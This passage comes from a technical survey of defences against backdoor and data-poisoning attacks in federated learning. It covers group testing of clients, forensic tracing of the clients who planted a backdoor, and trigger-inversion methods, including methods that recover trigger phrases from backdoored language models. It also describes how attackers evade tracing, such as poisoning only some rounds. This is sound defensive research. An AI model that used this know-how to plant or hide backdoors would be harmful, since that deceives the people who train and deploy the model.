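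By this measure, a detector that flagged nobody would score 10% on average over one to five attackers, so the count rule is only slightly better and the threshold rule is worse. But the measure weights a missed attacker and a wrongly flagged client equally. The threshold rule nearly eliminated the attack on CIFAR-10, so most of its mistakes there were probably false positives.

Test errors explain part of the difficulty. In the targeted attacks, the group tests were wrong 5.4% of the time on MNIST, 9.2% on CIFAR-10 and 19.5% on the skin lesions. If errors were independent, all eight CIFAR-10 tests would be right only about 46% of the time.

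The group-testing round requires about twice as much communication as an ordinary secure aggregation round, because the 15 clients fill 32 places across the eight groups. RFA requires about three times as much as an ordinary round, every round. FedGT's exact decoder is a bigger obstacle for large systems, because its computation grows exponentially with the number of groups. Xhemrishi and colleagues suggest approximate decoders for training with thousands of clients.

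### Testing in every round

Xhemrishi, Graell i Amat and Pejo (2025), in *Detect & Score*, repeated the group test in every round after the first, using different groups each time. They also adapted an older method, Quality Inference (QI), which gives clients points when their group improves the model more than another group does. The attackers they tested shifted all labels.

They measured detection by the F1 score, which combines the share of flagged clients that are malicious with the share of malicious clients that are flagged. A perfect detector scores 1. The table gives the scores on CIFAR-10 for IID data, then for non-IID data ($\alpha = 0.5$). The second column shows the score for flagging all 15 clients.

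| Attackers | Accuse everyone | FedGT, one round | FedGT, many rounds | QI, many rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.13 | 1.00 / 0.30 | 1.00 / 0.42 | 1.00 / 0.72 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 0.77 / 0.37 | 1.00 / 0.54 | 0.97 / 0.87 |
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.58 / 0.44 | 0.96 / 0.50 | 0.98 / 0.84 |
| 7 | 0.64 | 0.74 / 0.59 | 0.98 / 0.70 | 0.98 / 0.88 |

With non-IID data and five or seven attackers, one round of FedGT did worse than accusing everyone. More rounds helped, but QI did much better. The FedGT paper had already suggested that its test caused the poor results on non-IID data, because the test assumes that benign clients behave alike.

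Other methods also group clients but use different tests. *SMTFL* (Zhao, Dong and colleagues, 2025) changes the groups dynamically and detects poisoning by how a combined gradient affects the global model. *Optimized Client-side Detection of Model Poisoning Attacks in Federated learning* has clients test models on their own data and uses COMP to improve detection. Because malicious clients can send false reports, this approach has to handle dishonest testers as well as poisoned updates.

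### Group size and privacy

If each group in FedGT contains one client, the server sees every individual update, as in federated learning without secure aggregation. If a single group contains every client, FedGT is equivalent to full secure aggregation, and the server can't identify the malicious clients. Groups of intermediate size give the server some evidence about each client while preserving some privacy.

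Privacy doesn't depend on group size alone, because the server can add and subtract the sums of overlapping groups. In the six-client layout, each group has three members, but adding the sums for groups 1 and 3 and subtracting those for groups 2 and 4 cancels everything except twice the difference between B's update and E's. Xhemrishi and colleagues therefore measure privacy by the smallest number of clients that can remain in any such combination. This number is two for the six-client layout and four for their 15-client layout.

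The guarantee covers only the group sums. Suppose the server in the six-client example flags A and then asks for the sum of the same updates from the other five clients. The four group sums add up to twice the total for all six clients, so the server can halve that figure and subtract the new sum to get A's exact update, even though A might be innocent.

Testing over many rounds creates a similar risk. Late in training, a client's model barely changes from one round to the next, so the server could combine sums from different rounds as if the models hadn't changed. In *Detect & Score*, Xhemrishi and colleagues acknowledge that this may weaken privacy, and they leave the design of safer layouts as an open problem. Using the same groups every time would give the server no new combinations, but they found that it didn't improve detection.

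Larger groups protect clients better but are less likely to be free of attackers. The FedGT preprint describes a layout of 31 clients in ten groups of 12, which gives each client the privacy of a 12-client sum. With six attackers, a group of 12 has about a 4% chance of containing none of them. The published version uses 30 clients in 12 groups of six, which raises the chance to about 23%. The preprint reports that, with the larger groups, FedGT does noticeably worse than excluding the true attackers, and attributes this to the shortage of clean groups.

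### What a group test for backdoors would need

FedGT can use any test that distinguishes clean groups from contaminated ones. For the targeted attacks, Xhemrishi and colleagues measured how many clean pictures of the attacked class, such as horses, each group's model classified correctly. This works because the attackers mislabelled ordinary pictures of horses. But a model with a backdoor triggered by a yellow square still classifies ordinary pictures correctly, so its group could pass this test.

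The server would need to test for the backdoor without knowing the trigger. It might search each group's model for a trigger or measure how small changes in the weights affect the model, as SURA does for individual clients. Averaging would weaken the signal, since one attacker's update makes up a quarter of the average in a group of four but only a twelfth in a group of 12. Larger groups protect privacy better but make the backdoor harder to detect.

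The test would also have to measure what changed during the current round. Once the global model contains the backdoor, all the groups could test positive, even those with only benign clients, and the results would not show which clients were responsible.

FedGT assumes that malicious clients prepare their poisoned data before training and don't change their behaviour during it. Xhemrishi and colleagues consider this realistic for a few dozen banks or hospitals. Under the broader threat model common in backdoor research, an attacker could start poisoning after the single round in which the server tests the groups.

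## Tracing the responsible clients after a backdoor has been noticed

Detection during training can fail. When Jia and colleagues simulated 20 colluding clients among 100 on CIFAR-10, the backdoor still had an attack success rate (ASR) of 64% with either FLTrust or FLAME as the defense. The server may then deploy a model that classifies a cat with a yellow square as "truck".

If a user or an automatic monitor catches such a picture, the server has an input that activates the backdoor and the label the attacker wanted, neither of which it had during training. If the server has kept the clients' past updates, it can use this evidence to work out which clients planted the backdoor. FLForensics, which Jia and colleagues presented at the machine learning conference NeurIPS in 2025, is designed to do this.

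### Scoring clients on the caught input

During training, the server stores the global model and the clients' updates at regular intervals, by default every ten rounds. Let $x$ be the caught picture and $y$ the label "truck". The model's loss on this pair is

$$\ell(x, y; w) = -\log p_w(y \mid x)$$

where $p_w(y \mid x)$ is the probability that a model with weights $w$ gives to "truck". The loss is high in an untrained model and low in a backdoored one. FLForensics estimates how much each client contributed to the fall.

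For a small step from $w_t$ to $w_{t+1}$, the change in loss is approximately the gradient of the loss multiplied by the step. Adding this up over $R$ rounds gives

$$\ell(x,y;w_0) - \ell(x,y;w_R) \approx -\sum_{t} \nabla \ell(x,y;w_t)^\top (w_{t+1} - w_t)$$

To score client $i$, Jia and colleagues replace each global step with the step the server would have taken if it had used only that client's update. They also add up only the stored rounds in which the client took part, $\Omega_i$:

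$$s_i = -\sum_{t \in \Omega_i} \eta_t\, \nabla \ell(x,y;w_t)^\top \Delta_{i,t}$$

In the experiments, every update is rescaled to length 1, so a client's score depends on the direction of its updates and not their size.

Suppose a network has only two weights. In one stored round, the loss on the caught picture falls by 2 for each unit added to the first weight and rises by 1 for each unit added to the second, so the gradient is $(-2, 1)$. A client's update is $(0.6, 0.8)$, which has length 1. With a learning rate of 1, this round adds $-(-2 \times 0.6 + 1 \times 0.8) = 0.4$ to the client's score.

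The score measures change from the global model that the client received, so an honest client is not blamed for a backdoor that was already in that model.

Gradient-based scores are also suited to cases where participants collude. Removing one participant's contribution from the model and checking whether the misclassification disappears can miss colluders, because if two of them trained the same backdoor into the model, it may survive the removal of either one. *UTrace* (Rose, Lycklama et al., 2024) shows that in an idealised setting, even perfect removal fails once two participants hold the same poisoned examples. It uses gradient-based scores instead, because one participant's score does not depend on how many others hold copies. The system is for a related kind of training, in which participants split their encrypted data among several servers.

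### Separating colluders from the haulage firm

The haulage firm may score as high as a colluder because its updates make the model more likely to output "truck" for almost any picture.

FLForensics deals with this by computing a second score, $s_i'$, in the same way but on an image of random noise labelled "truck". The haulage firm should score highly on both images. A malicious client should score highly on the caught picture but not on the noise, because its poisoned examples label pictures with the yellow square as "truck". A vet with few pictures of trucks should score low on both.

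The server turns the scores into a list of suspects as follows:

1. It groups clients with similar pairs of scores using HDBSCAN, the clustering method that FLAME also uses. To compare distances fairly, it first divides each kind of score by its range.
2. It keeps the groups whose average first score is positive.
3. It adds up the second scores in these groups and divides by the sum of their first scores. The result is the threshold.
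4. It flags every kept group whose own ratio of second to first scores is at or below the threshold. Clients that belong to no group get the same test individually.

The following scores are invented, and each client counts as its own group.

| Client | Score on caught picture | Score on noise | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious client | 6 | 1 | 0.17 |
| Haulage firm | 4 | 6 | 1.50 |
| Vet | -1 | -1 | not needed |

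The server drops the vet because its first score is negative. The threshold is $(1+6)/(6+4) = 0.7$, so the server flags the malicious client and clears the haulage firm. It would have flagged both if it had used only the first score.

The server can flag several groups at once without being given the number of attackers. However, the threshold is a weighted average of the kept groups' ratios, so at least one group always falls at or below it. FLForensics therefore flags at least one client whenever any group has a positive average first score, even if no client is malicious. The rule for ungrouped clients is also flawed because, as written, it doesn't require a positive first score. A client with a negative first score and a positive second score has a negative ratio and can be flagged.

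### How accurately it traces clients

Jia and colleagues tested FLForensics on four image datasets and a set of tweets, with three attacks on each. Two attacks used triggers, and the third used unusual examples without a trigger. All clients took part in every round, and 20% were malicious, which meant 20 of 100 clients on four of the datasets and eight of 40 on the fifth, a set of fruit photographs.

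FLForensics classified 95% to 100% of clients correctly and made no errors in 11 of the 15 combinations. It was least accurate on the attack without a trigger on the fruit photographs, where it missed one of the eight malicious clients and flagged one of the 32 benign ones. FLDetector usually did much worse in the same experiments.

On CIFAR-10, a version without the second score, which used only the caught picture, flagged nine or ten of the 80 benign clients in each attack, while the full method flagged none. Nine or ten is about the number one would expect, because Jia and colleagues split the clients into ten groups and gave each group extra examples of one class, so about ten clients had many examples of the target label.

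With 40 malicious clients on CIFAR-10, FLForensics missed two and flagged none of the 60 benign clients. It missed three of 20 malicious clients when the data were more skewed than usual. It made no errors when only 10% of clients took part in each round, but in that test the server stored every round.

Identifying the malicious clients also helped repair the model. In the CIFAR-10 attack without a trigger, FLForensics missed two malicious clients, but retraining without the 18 it caught still reduced the attack success rate from 17.4% to 5.6% and slightly raised clean accuracy.

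The stored models and updates took up between 3 and 22 GB. For CIFAR-10, 150 stored rounds contained 15,000 updates and needed about 15 GB, or roughly 1 MB per update. Storing only ten rounds still exposed every malicious client, but three benign clients were then accused too. The networks were small, and storage grows in proportion to their size. For a model with a billion weights, at four bytes per weight, 15,000 updates would take up about 60 TB.

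Storing updates also creates a privacy risk, since someone who breaks into the server after training could read them. Under secure aggregation, the server has no individual updates to store. *FedAttr* (2026) describes a way to trace clients under secure aggregation by comparing the sums of updates from different subsets of clients. However, the method is meant to find clients who trained on watermarked documents, and it assumes that everyone follows the protocol.

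### Attackers who poison less often

The table shows the CIFAR-10 results when each of the 20 malicious clients decided at random, in every round, whether to poison its update.

| Probability of poisoning | ASR (%) | Malicious clients missed (%) | Benign clients flagged (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 68.2 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 61.2 | 5 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 54.5 | 10 | 1.3 |
| 0.2 | 20.0 | 35 | 1.3 |

Jia and colleagues conclude that an attacker faces a dilemma, because evading FLForensics makes the attack less effective. The results mostly support this, but the trade-off is gradual. At a probability of 0.5, the backdoor still worked more than half the time and two malicious clients escaped detection, while at 0.2, seven escaped.

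Attackers who poisoned every fifth round did so as often, on average, as those who poisoned each round with probability 0.2. But their attack success rate was 73.0%, and FLForensics identified all of them without flagging any benign clients. The fixed schedule may have made them easier to trace, because the server stored every tenth round. If the two schedules lined up, every stored round contained poisoned updates. A server would probably do better to store random rounds and keep them secret, so that attackers cannot time their poisoning to avoid them.

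FLForensics was least reliable when the attack failed. With a 2×2-pixel trigger, the ASR was 0.1%, and FLForensics missed all 20 malicious clients and flagged ten benign ones. With a 3×3 trigger, the ASR was 14.2%, and FLForensics made no errors. Missing clients whose attack failed may do little harm, but the false accusations would still matter to the ten benign clients.

### What the theorems assume

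Jia and colleagues prove that malicious clients score at least as high on the caught input as benign clients that have few examples of the target label. They also prove that the gap $s_i' - s_i$ is no larger for a malicious client than for a benign one.

The proofs assume that all clients take part in every stored round and that the loss is locally linear, so the gradient gives the exact effect of an update. They also assume that the second input is a real example of the target class, although the main experiments use random noise instead.

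The strongest assumption is in the definition of an attack. In every stored round, a malicious client's update must leave the loss on the caught input no higher, and the loss on the second input no lower, than any benign client's update would. Given local linearity, this already ranks the clients within each round, and the proof mainly sums over the rounds. The definition excludes attackers who poison only occasionally. The theorems also don't guarantee that the clustering will separate malicious clients from benign ones.

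### Catching the right input

FLForensics assumes that the caught input activates a backdoor. If the model has made an ordinary mistake instead, the malicious clients may not have caused it, and the rule may classify innocent clients as malicious.

Jia and colleagues propose a check based on the same scores. If the ratio of second to first scores lies between 0.2 and 5 in every kept group, the server treats the misclassification as an ordinary mistake. The check correctly identified 48 of 50 triggered inputs and 49 of 50 ordinary mistakes.

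Ordinary mistakes are probably far more common than triggered inputs in a deployed model. Suppose one misclassified input in 1,000 contains a trigger. At these rates, the check would usually flag it but would also flag about 20 ordinary mistakes, so roughly one in 21 flagged inputs would contain a trigger. The server would need further evidence before accusing anyone, such as several suspicious inputs that share a visible pattern. If the server had recovered the trigger from the model, it could add the trigger to clean pictures instead of waiting for an attack.

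Rose and colleagues note that the person reporting the input might also be dishonest and choose one to incriminate an innocent participant. They assume reports are honest and suggest cryptographic commitments as a safeguard. Jia and colleagues leave deliberately crafted inputs to future work.

Even a genuine input provides evidence about only one backdoor, so a picture with the yellow square might not expose colluders who planted a different trigger. Jia and colleagues did not test FLForensics on split triggers. It might still work on them, since a client that trains on one quarter of the square can also strengthen the model's response to the whole square.

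### Tracing through attendance records

Before FLForensics, *Never Too Late* (Zeng, Zhou and colleagues, 2022) tried to trace backdoors in federated learning. It used a caught backdoor input to find the rounds in which poisoning occurred, and then checked which clients had taken part in them.

The server runs the picture that exposed the backdoor through the global model from every round and compares each output with that of the released model. A sudden change in similarity suggests that the backdoor became stronger in that round. Three anomaly detectors vote on which changes are suspicious, and the server flags clients who took part in more than two of the suspicious rounds.

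Zeng and colleagues reason that an attacker has at least a 50% chance of appearing in an attack round, compared with less than 10% for a benign client. An attacker is therefore about 25 times as likely as a benign client to appear in both of two attack rounds. But if there are three attackers and 97 benign clients, a client that appears in both still has only about a 44% chance of being an attacker. Appearing in a third attack round raises this to about 79%, provided the server has identified the rounds correctly.

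The experiments used MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, with ten of 100 clients sampled per round. When the attackers used the full trigger, 82% to 88% of the rounds the server flagged as attacks were real attack rounds. The server missed many other attack rounds, especially when there were more of them, because further poisoning barely changes the output once the backdoor is established.

Identifying the malicious clients was harder. With three attackers using the full trigger on MNIST, 69% of the clients the server accused were malicious, and it identified 83% of the attackers. With ten attackers using a split trigger on Fashion-MNIST, these figures fell to 46% and 41%.

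Subtracting the flagged clients' updates from the released MNIST model reduced the full trigger's attack success rate from 97.6% to 5.6% and the split trigger's from 98.4% to 18.0%. Zeng and colleagues attribute the difference to the need to find clients with every piece of the split trigger. Clean accuracy fell by 1.6 points for the full trigger and 3.5 points for the split trigger.

FLForensics is much more accurate in its own experiments, probably because it examines each client's update directly. Attendance can't be used to identify suspects if every client takes part in every round, as in most of the FLForensics tests. But the attendance method requires only the global models and lists of participants, so a server could in principle use it under secure aggregation.

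### Tracing a prediction through the network's neurons

Gill, Anwar and Gulzar, who also wrote *FedDefender*, take another approach in *TraceFL* (2023), dividing the credit for a single prediction among the clients whose models the server has just averaged.

Averaging makes this possible because each neuron's weights in the global model are a weighted sum of the clients' weights. Before the neuron applies its activation function, its response to an input splits into one part per client. TraceFL gives client $k$ the score

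$$T_k = \frac{n_k}{n} \sum_j \beta_j\, c_j\, (w_{k,j} \cdot z_j)$$

Here $z_j$ is the input that neuron $j$ receives in the global model, $w_{k,j}$ contains client $k$'s weights for that neuron, and $c_j$ measures how strongly the neuron affects the prediction. The factor $\beta_j$ gives more importance to later layers. TraceFL converts the scores into positive shares that add up to 1 and identifies the client with the largest share.

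Gill and colleagues tested TraceFL on wrong predictions by giving one of ten clients false labels for one class. TraceFL identified that client 99.3% of the time on average across 18 combinations of dataset and data skew. FedDebug, their earlier tool, averaged 32% on the image datasets.

Each of these tests had only one faulty client, and none used a trigger. TraceFL ranks all the clients but has no rule for how many to accuse and no second score to separate a colluder from the haulage firm. In the tests on correct predictions, Gill and colleagues counted an answer as right if the top-ranked client had examples of the predicted label, so the haulage firm would count as right for "truck". TraceFL examines the client models from a single round, so it can't identify a client that planted the backdoor earlier and was absent from that round.

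In *ProToken*, Gill, Humayun and colleagues (2026) extend the idea to language models by adding up each client's scores over all the tokens (words or parts of words) in an answer. To test whether the method found the clients responsible, they planted a trigger phrase that made the model refuse to answer. With two malicious clients among six, the method was right 98.6% of the time on average across four models and four subject areas. With 25 among 55, it was right 92.0% of the time on one model and 95.2% on another.

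An answer counted as correct if the top-ranked client was any of the malicious ones. A random guess would be correct about 33% of the time in the smaller test and 45% in the larger, and even 100% accuracy could leave 24 of the 25 attackers unidentified. The malicious clients received clearly higher scores than the benign ones, so a suitable cut-off might identify the rest, but Gill and colleagues did not test one.

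## How a trigger is recovered from a trained network

Trigger inversion starts from the trained network, so unlike FLForensics, it doesn't require someone to first catch an image that contains the trigger. The defender searches for an input pattern that activates a backdoor, usually using some clean data. Researchers first developed the technique for single networks that a user had downloaded or paid someone else to train. A federated server is in much the same position because it has the global model's weights but has never seen the training data.

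### Searching for the smallest pattern

Most later methods build on *Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2019). The defender doesn't know the target label, so the method tries every class in turn. For each class, it looks for the smallest pattern that makes the network assign almost any picture to that class.

The pattern has two parts. The mask $m$ gives each pixel position a number between 0 and 1, and the pattern $d$ gives it a colour. Together they change a picture $x$ into

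$$x' = (1-m)\,x + m\,d$$

A pixel with a mask value of 0 stays unchanged, and one with a value of 1 takes the pattern's colour. If the mask value is 0.25, a pixel with brightness 0.8 and a pattern value of 0.4 becomes $0.75 \times 0.8 + 0.25 \times 0.4 = 0.7$. An attacker's patch normally replaces pixels completely, but allowing values between 0 and 1 lets the defender adjust the mask in small steps by gradient descent.

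For a candidate class $y$, the method minimises

$$\frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{x \in X} \ell\big(y, f(x')\big) + \lambda \sum_{i,j} m_{ij}$$

Here $X$ is a set of clean pictures and $f$ is the network, whose weights stay fixed. The first term is the average loss for the answer $y$. The second is the size of the mask, which equals the number of covered pixels if every value is 0 or 1. If $\lambda$ is too large, the search returns an almost empty mask that doesn't change the network's answers. If $\lambda$ is too small, the mask can cover most of the picture. Wang and colleagues adjusted $\lambda$ during the search so that the pattern still changed the network's answer to $y$ for more than 99% of the pictures.

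Suppose the pictures have 32×32 pixels and adding a yellow square of 16 pixels to any of them makes the network classify it as "truck". The search for "truck" can then succeed with a mask of size 16 or less, because the square already works on any picture. The network has no such trigger for "ship", so a pattern for that class has to override the features that identify cats, trucks and other objects, which might take 100 pixels.

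If a trigger reliably works, the smallest possible mask for its target label cannot be larger than the trigger, so this part of the argument is nearly guaranteed. The claim that the other classes need much larger masks assumes that the attacker chose a small trigger, probably so that people wouldn't notice it.

### Testing whether a mask is unusually small

Suppose the search on a ten-class network returns masks of size 98, 105, 110, 95, 102, 99, 107, 101, 104 and 22, where the last is for the class "truck". Neural Cleanse scores each size by its distance from the median, scaled by the median absolute deviation (MAD), as in FedMAST.

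The median is 101.5 and the MAD is 3.5. Multiplying by 1.4826 makes the MAD comparable to a standard deviation when the data follow a normal distribution, and gives about 5.19. The mask for "truck" is 79.5 below the median, so its score is 79.5 / 5.19, or about 15.3, far above the usual cut-off of 2. The next highest score is 1.6, for the mask of size 110, and the method ignores large masks anyway.

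The ordinary mean and standard deviation would work less well here, because the small mask lowers the mean to 94.3 and raises the standard deviation to about 26. "Truck" would then score only about 2.8.

Wang and colleagues tested six backdoored networks that recognised digits, traffic signs or faces. The smallest mask in each scored above 3, while the smallest in each clean counterpart scored below 2. But the test also flagged 23 uninfected labels in a face recognition network with 1,283 labels. Chance alone could produce that many, because if benign mask sizes followed a normal distribution, about 2.3% of them, or 29 out of 1,282, would fall below the cut-off. By the same reasoning, about one in five clean ten-class networks would have at least one label flagged, which would be a nuisance for a server that scanned its global model every round.

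The search recovered triggers close to the planted ones in the four networks where the attacker had only poisoned the training data with a white square, and it found the square in the correct corner each time.

| Network | Size of planted trigger | Size of recovered mask |
|---|---|---|
| Digits | 16 | 12.0 |
| Traffic signs | 16 | 14.7 |
| Faces, 1,283 people | 25 | 22.8 |
| Faces, 65 people | 576 | 171.1 |

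The recovered masks are smaller because the size penalty removes any pixel that isn't needed to activate the backdoor. They still had an attack success rate (ASR) above 97.5%. If the trigger is split into pieces, the penalty could produce a mask that covers only one piece.

The outlier test also depends on most classes being clean, which may not hold if colluders choose different target labels. Suppose five of the ten classes had masks between 20 and 28 and the other five had masks between 99 and 107. The median would fall between the two groups, and no class would score above 0.8. In the experiments by Wang and colleagues, the test could flag up to three infected labels among ten digits, and it became unreliable with more than eight among 43 traffic signs. The searches still recovered the correct trigger for every infected traffic sign, so a person looking through the patterns could have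 spotted them.

### Looking inside the network

Trucks have features, such as large wheels, that can also make the network more likely to classify a picture as a truck. A search that uses only the network's final outputs may find one of these features instead of the trigger. Liu, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *ABS*, planted a yellow rectangle in a network as the trigger for "airplane", and found that about 40% of Neural Cleanse's searches returned something like a wing instead.

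Artificial Brain Stimulation (ABS) looks for the neurons responsible for a backdoor before looking for the trigger. It runs the network on a clean picture, then changes the output of one neuron at a time while holding the others in that layer fixed. In the paper's example, a neuron has a value of 20 on a clean picture, and raising it to 70 increases the network's output for "car" from 0.1 to 1.2, enough to change the answer to "car". If raising it also changes the answer to "car" for pictures of every other class, the neuron may be part of a backdoor.

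A neuron that responds to wheels might also raise the score for "truck" on every picture. ABS therefore finds the smallest increase each neuron causes in each label's score across the pictures, then ranks neurons by the difference between their two highest values. Suppose these values are 5 for "truck" and 1 for the next label in one neuron, and 6 for "truck" and 5 for "car" in another. ABS ranks the first neuron higher because its difference is 4, compared with 1 for the second. The second neuron probably represents a feature that cars and trucks share.

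The method then searches for a trigger that activates the suspected neuron. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) explains that the search also tries to keep the trigger small and leave the other neurons in the layer unchanged. Leaving them unchanged helps rule out false suspects, because an ordinary feature usually affects many neurons together. ABS reports a backdoor only if the resulting trigger changes the network's answer on the clean pictures.

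Liu and colleagues tested 177 backdoored and 144 clean networks. With one picture per class, they detected over 90% of the backdoors in most settings. Neural Cleanse needed far more data. For triggers covering 6% of a CIFAR-10 picture, its detection rate was about 67% with all 50,000 training pictures and 20% with ten.

ABS assumes that each target label has only one trigger and that stimulating one neuron is enough to reveal it. Colluders who each train on a different piece of a trigger could break both assumptions, since the network may learn the pieces separately.

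### Choosing which labels to search

Searching every class takes time. Neural Cleanse needed 14.6 seconds per label on the face-recognition network with 1,283 labels, or 5.2 hours in total. The search takes even longer if the trigger works on only one class, such as a yellow square that makes the network classify cats as trucks but doesn't affect ships. The defender then has to search every ordered pair of classes, which means 90 searches for ten classes and 999,000 for a thousand.

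Wang and colleagues saved time by stopping all the searches early and continuing only with the most promising labels, but the true target may not look promising at first. *Backdoor Scanning for Deep Neural Networks through K-Arm Optimization* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2021) lets the defender keep revising which labels to search. The method borrows from the multi-armed bandit problem, in which a gambler must divide a limited number of plays among slot machines with unknown payouts. Each machine, or "arm", corresponds to a label or pair of labels that the defender could search.

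After two rounds on every arm, K-Arm works on one arm at a time. It picks at random 30% of the time and otherwise takes the arm with the highest score:

$$A = \frac{s_1 - s}{T} + \frac{\beta}{s}$$

Here $s_1$ is the size of the first working mask for that arm, $s$ is the current size and $T$ is the time spent on it so far. The first term rewards fast progress, which matters most early on, and the second rewards small masks. (The paper prints the difference as $s - s_1$, which would penalise progress and contradicts its own explanation.)

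Before searching for a trigger, K-Arm drops labels that the network rarely scores highly on clean pictures. Poisoned training links the target label to ordinary features of the altered pictures, so a backdoored network tends to give "truck" a raised score even on pictures of cats without a yellow square. On ImageNet, this step reduced 1,000 candidate labels to 20.

The other step compares how large a pattern is needed to change the network's classification in each direction between two classes. A small pattern may make the network classify cats as dogs because the two classes are similar, but then a small pattern should also make it classify dogs as cats. A backdoor is more likely if a small pattern is enough to change cats to trucks but changing trucks to cats takes a large one.

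Shen and colleagues compared these methods on networks from TrojAI, a US government competition in backdoor detection. Each cell gives the percentage of networks classified correctly, then the average time per network in seconds.

| Method | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse, early choice of labels | 51 / 3,708 | 58 / 3,483 | 55 / 3,210 |
| ABS | 62 / 1,527 | 71 / 1,435 | 79 / 525 |
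| K-Arm | 76 / 1,957 | 79 / 1,740 | 82 / 1,624 |
| K-Arm, dropping unlikely labels | 75 / 141 | 79 / 166 | 80 / 111 |
| K-Arm, with both extra steps | 89 / 341 | 91 / 291 | 89 / 204 |

The full version of Neural Cleanse took more than 30,000 seconds per network in these rounds. Dropping unlikely labels made K-Arm roughly ten times as fast with almost no loss of accuracy. Checking in both directions raised accuracy by 9 to 14 points. Even so, in about 10% of a sample of backdoored networks, the true target label never ended up with the smallest mask.

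### Triggers that are not patches

A photo filter can also serve as a trigger. It changes nearly every pixel, and by different amounts in different pictures, so no fixed mask and pattern can reproduce it. *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers* (Wang, Mei and colleagues, 2022) points out that methods that look for a fixed pixel pattern miss such triggers. ABS was an early exception. It recovered simple filters, because a filter can activate a suspicious neuron just as a patch can.

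*CSO-LLM* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports that several later methods replace the mask and pattern with a small neural network that learns how the attacker alters a picture, so the defender need not guess in advance whether the trigger is a patch, a filter or something else. But the network is so flexible that it might learn to draw objects of the target class, such as trucks, instead of recovering the trigger. A 2024 method by Xu and colleagues therefore tries to separate a picture's normal content from the trigger, which is called decoupling benign features.

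Li and colleagues describe a related approach called class subspace orthogonalization (CSO). The search can move pictures into a target label using both the trigger and the normal features of its class, but a clean label has only the normal features. Penalising changes that resemble normal features therefore makes clean labels much harder to reach, while the target label can still be reached through the trigger. The team applied the method first to images and then to text, where triggers are harder to distinguish from normal features.

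### Recovering words and phrases

A search for an image trigger can change a pixel's color slightly and check whether that helps. Text consists of discrete tokens, so gradient descent can't change a word in small steps. Trying every possibility is also infeasible, because a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens has over three quadrillion three-token sequences.

PICCOLO, from 2022, searches for a trigger among embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent tokens inside a language model. *Trojan Attacks and Defenses on Deep Neural Networks*, a Purdue University dissertation, describes how PICCOLO converts the model into an equivalent form that gradients can pass through, then estimates how likely each word is to be part of the trigger. Finally, PICCOLO checks whether the model is unusually sensitive to the most likely words.

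CSO-LLM, published in June 2026, searches the tokens themselves. It applies to language models that classify text with one-token answers, such as "positive" or "negative" for a film review. Let $z$ be a candidate trigger added to a review $x$ whose true class is $s$, and let $t$ be the suspected target label. The method starts from the average margin

$$M_t(z) = \mathrm{avg}_x\big[\,p(s \mid x, z) - p(t \mid x, z)\,\big]$$

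which is low when the candidate pushes reviews towards $t$. Unfortunately, words like "captivating" also push negative reviews towards "positive", even in a clean model. CSO-LLM therefore adds a penalty:

$$C_t(z) = \mathrm{avg}_{x,x'} \cos\big(\phi(x,z) - \phi(x),\; \phi(x') - \phi(x)\big)$$

Here $\phi$ gives the model's internal features at a chosen layer, and $x'$ is a clean review from class $t$. The penalty is high if adding $z$ moves a negative review's features toward those of genuinely positive reviews. The method ranks candidates by $M_t(z) + \lambda C_t(z)$, lowest first.

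Li and colleagues illustrate this with a small model that classifies a film review as positive when it contains "Tell me seriously". By margin alone, "Effective" is the best single token (0.241) and "seriously" ranks 830th (0.798). The penalty is 0.327 for "Effective" and 0.100 for "seriously". With $\lambda = 50$, their totals are 16.6 and 5.8, so "Effective" drops to 2,354th and "seriously" rises to second.

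To build longer phrases, the search keeps the 20 best tokens, tries adding every token in the vocabulary at every position in each, and again keeps the best 20. It stops when another token barely improves the score. With the 58,000 English tokens that Li and colleagues allowed, finding a three-token phrase requires testing about 5.9 million candidates per class instead of 195 trillion.

The experiments covered two model families, Flan-T5 and Qwen3, with ten backdoored models in each setting. The table gives results for film reviews. Each cell has two numbers, both counting how many of the 30 tokens in ten copies of "Tell me seriously" the method recovered. The first is for attackers who added the phrase only to reviews that were already positive, and the second is for attackers who added it to negative reviews and changed the labels. UAT is a 2019 method that looks for any phrase that causes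 a model to give a wrong answer.

| Model | CSO-LLM | PICCOLO | UAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5-small | 27 / 30 | 5 / 2 | 11 / 8 |
| Flan-T5-large | 28 / 30 | 2 / 0 | 14 / 8 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 25 / 30 | 4 / 2 | 7 / 1 |
| Qwen3-4B | 25 / 30 | 2 / 3 | 1 / 2 |

CSO-LLM recovered every token when the attacker had changed the labels. A count of 25 means that the method recovered the full set of words in only five to eight of the ten models. The other trigger was the single token "mb", which CSO-LLM found in at least eight of ten film review models in every setting.

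In the same two settings, PICCOLO flagged eight or nine of the ten backdoored Qwen3-0.6B models and no clean ones, but it recovered almost none of the trigger. A method can therefore detect a backdoor well and still reveal little about what activates it. Li and colleagues ran PICCOLO with shorter triggers than its default, among other changes, so the original version might do somewhat better or worse.

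The token search took about 23 hours for one Qwen3-0.6B model with two classes on a single A100 GPU. A version that searches embeddings took 20 minutes and detected backdoors almost as well, but it doesn't return a trigger phrase. A server could use the fast version regularly and run the slow one only when the fast one detects a possible backdoor.

### Asking a language model to guess the trigger

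*BadLLM-TG* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, March 2026) replaces the search with a large language model, Llama-3.3-70B. The model proposes a trigger and inserts it into clean texts, and the suspect model's loss indicates whether the trigger worked. Llama then revises its instructions and proposes another trigger.

The method first identifies the likely target label. It takes the 5% of training texts on which the suspect model's confidence varied most early in training, because poisoned examples tend to stand out by this measure, and picks the most common label among them. It then gives the language model training texts with that label, some of which contain the trigger, to produce an initial guess at the trigger.

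In the one example Zhang and colleagues describe in detail, the language model picked out the letters "cf" in a review. When it put "cf" at the start of another review, the suspect model's answer flipped. They don't report how often the method recovers the true trigger, only how well the repaired models resist it. Two of the four attacks they tested used a writing style or a sentence structure as the trigger, so there was no single phrase to recover.

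BadLLM-TG needs the poisoned training data, which a federated server doesn't have. A client could run it on its own data, but an honest client's data contain no trigger.

### Models without a fixed list of labels

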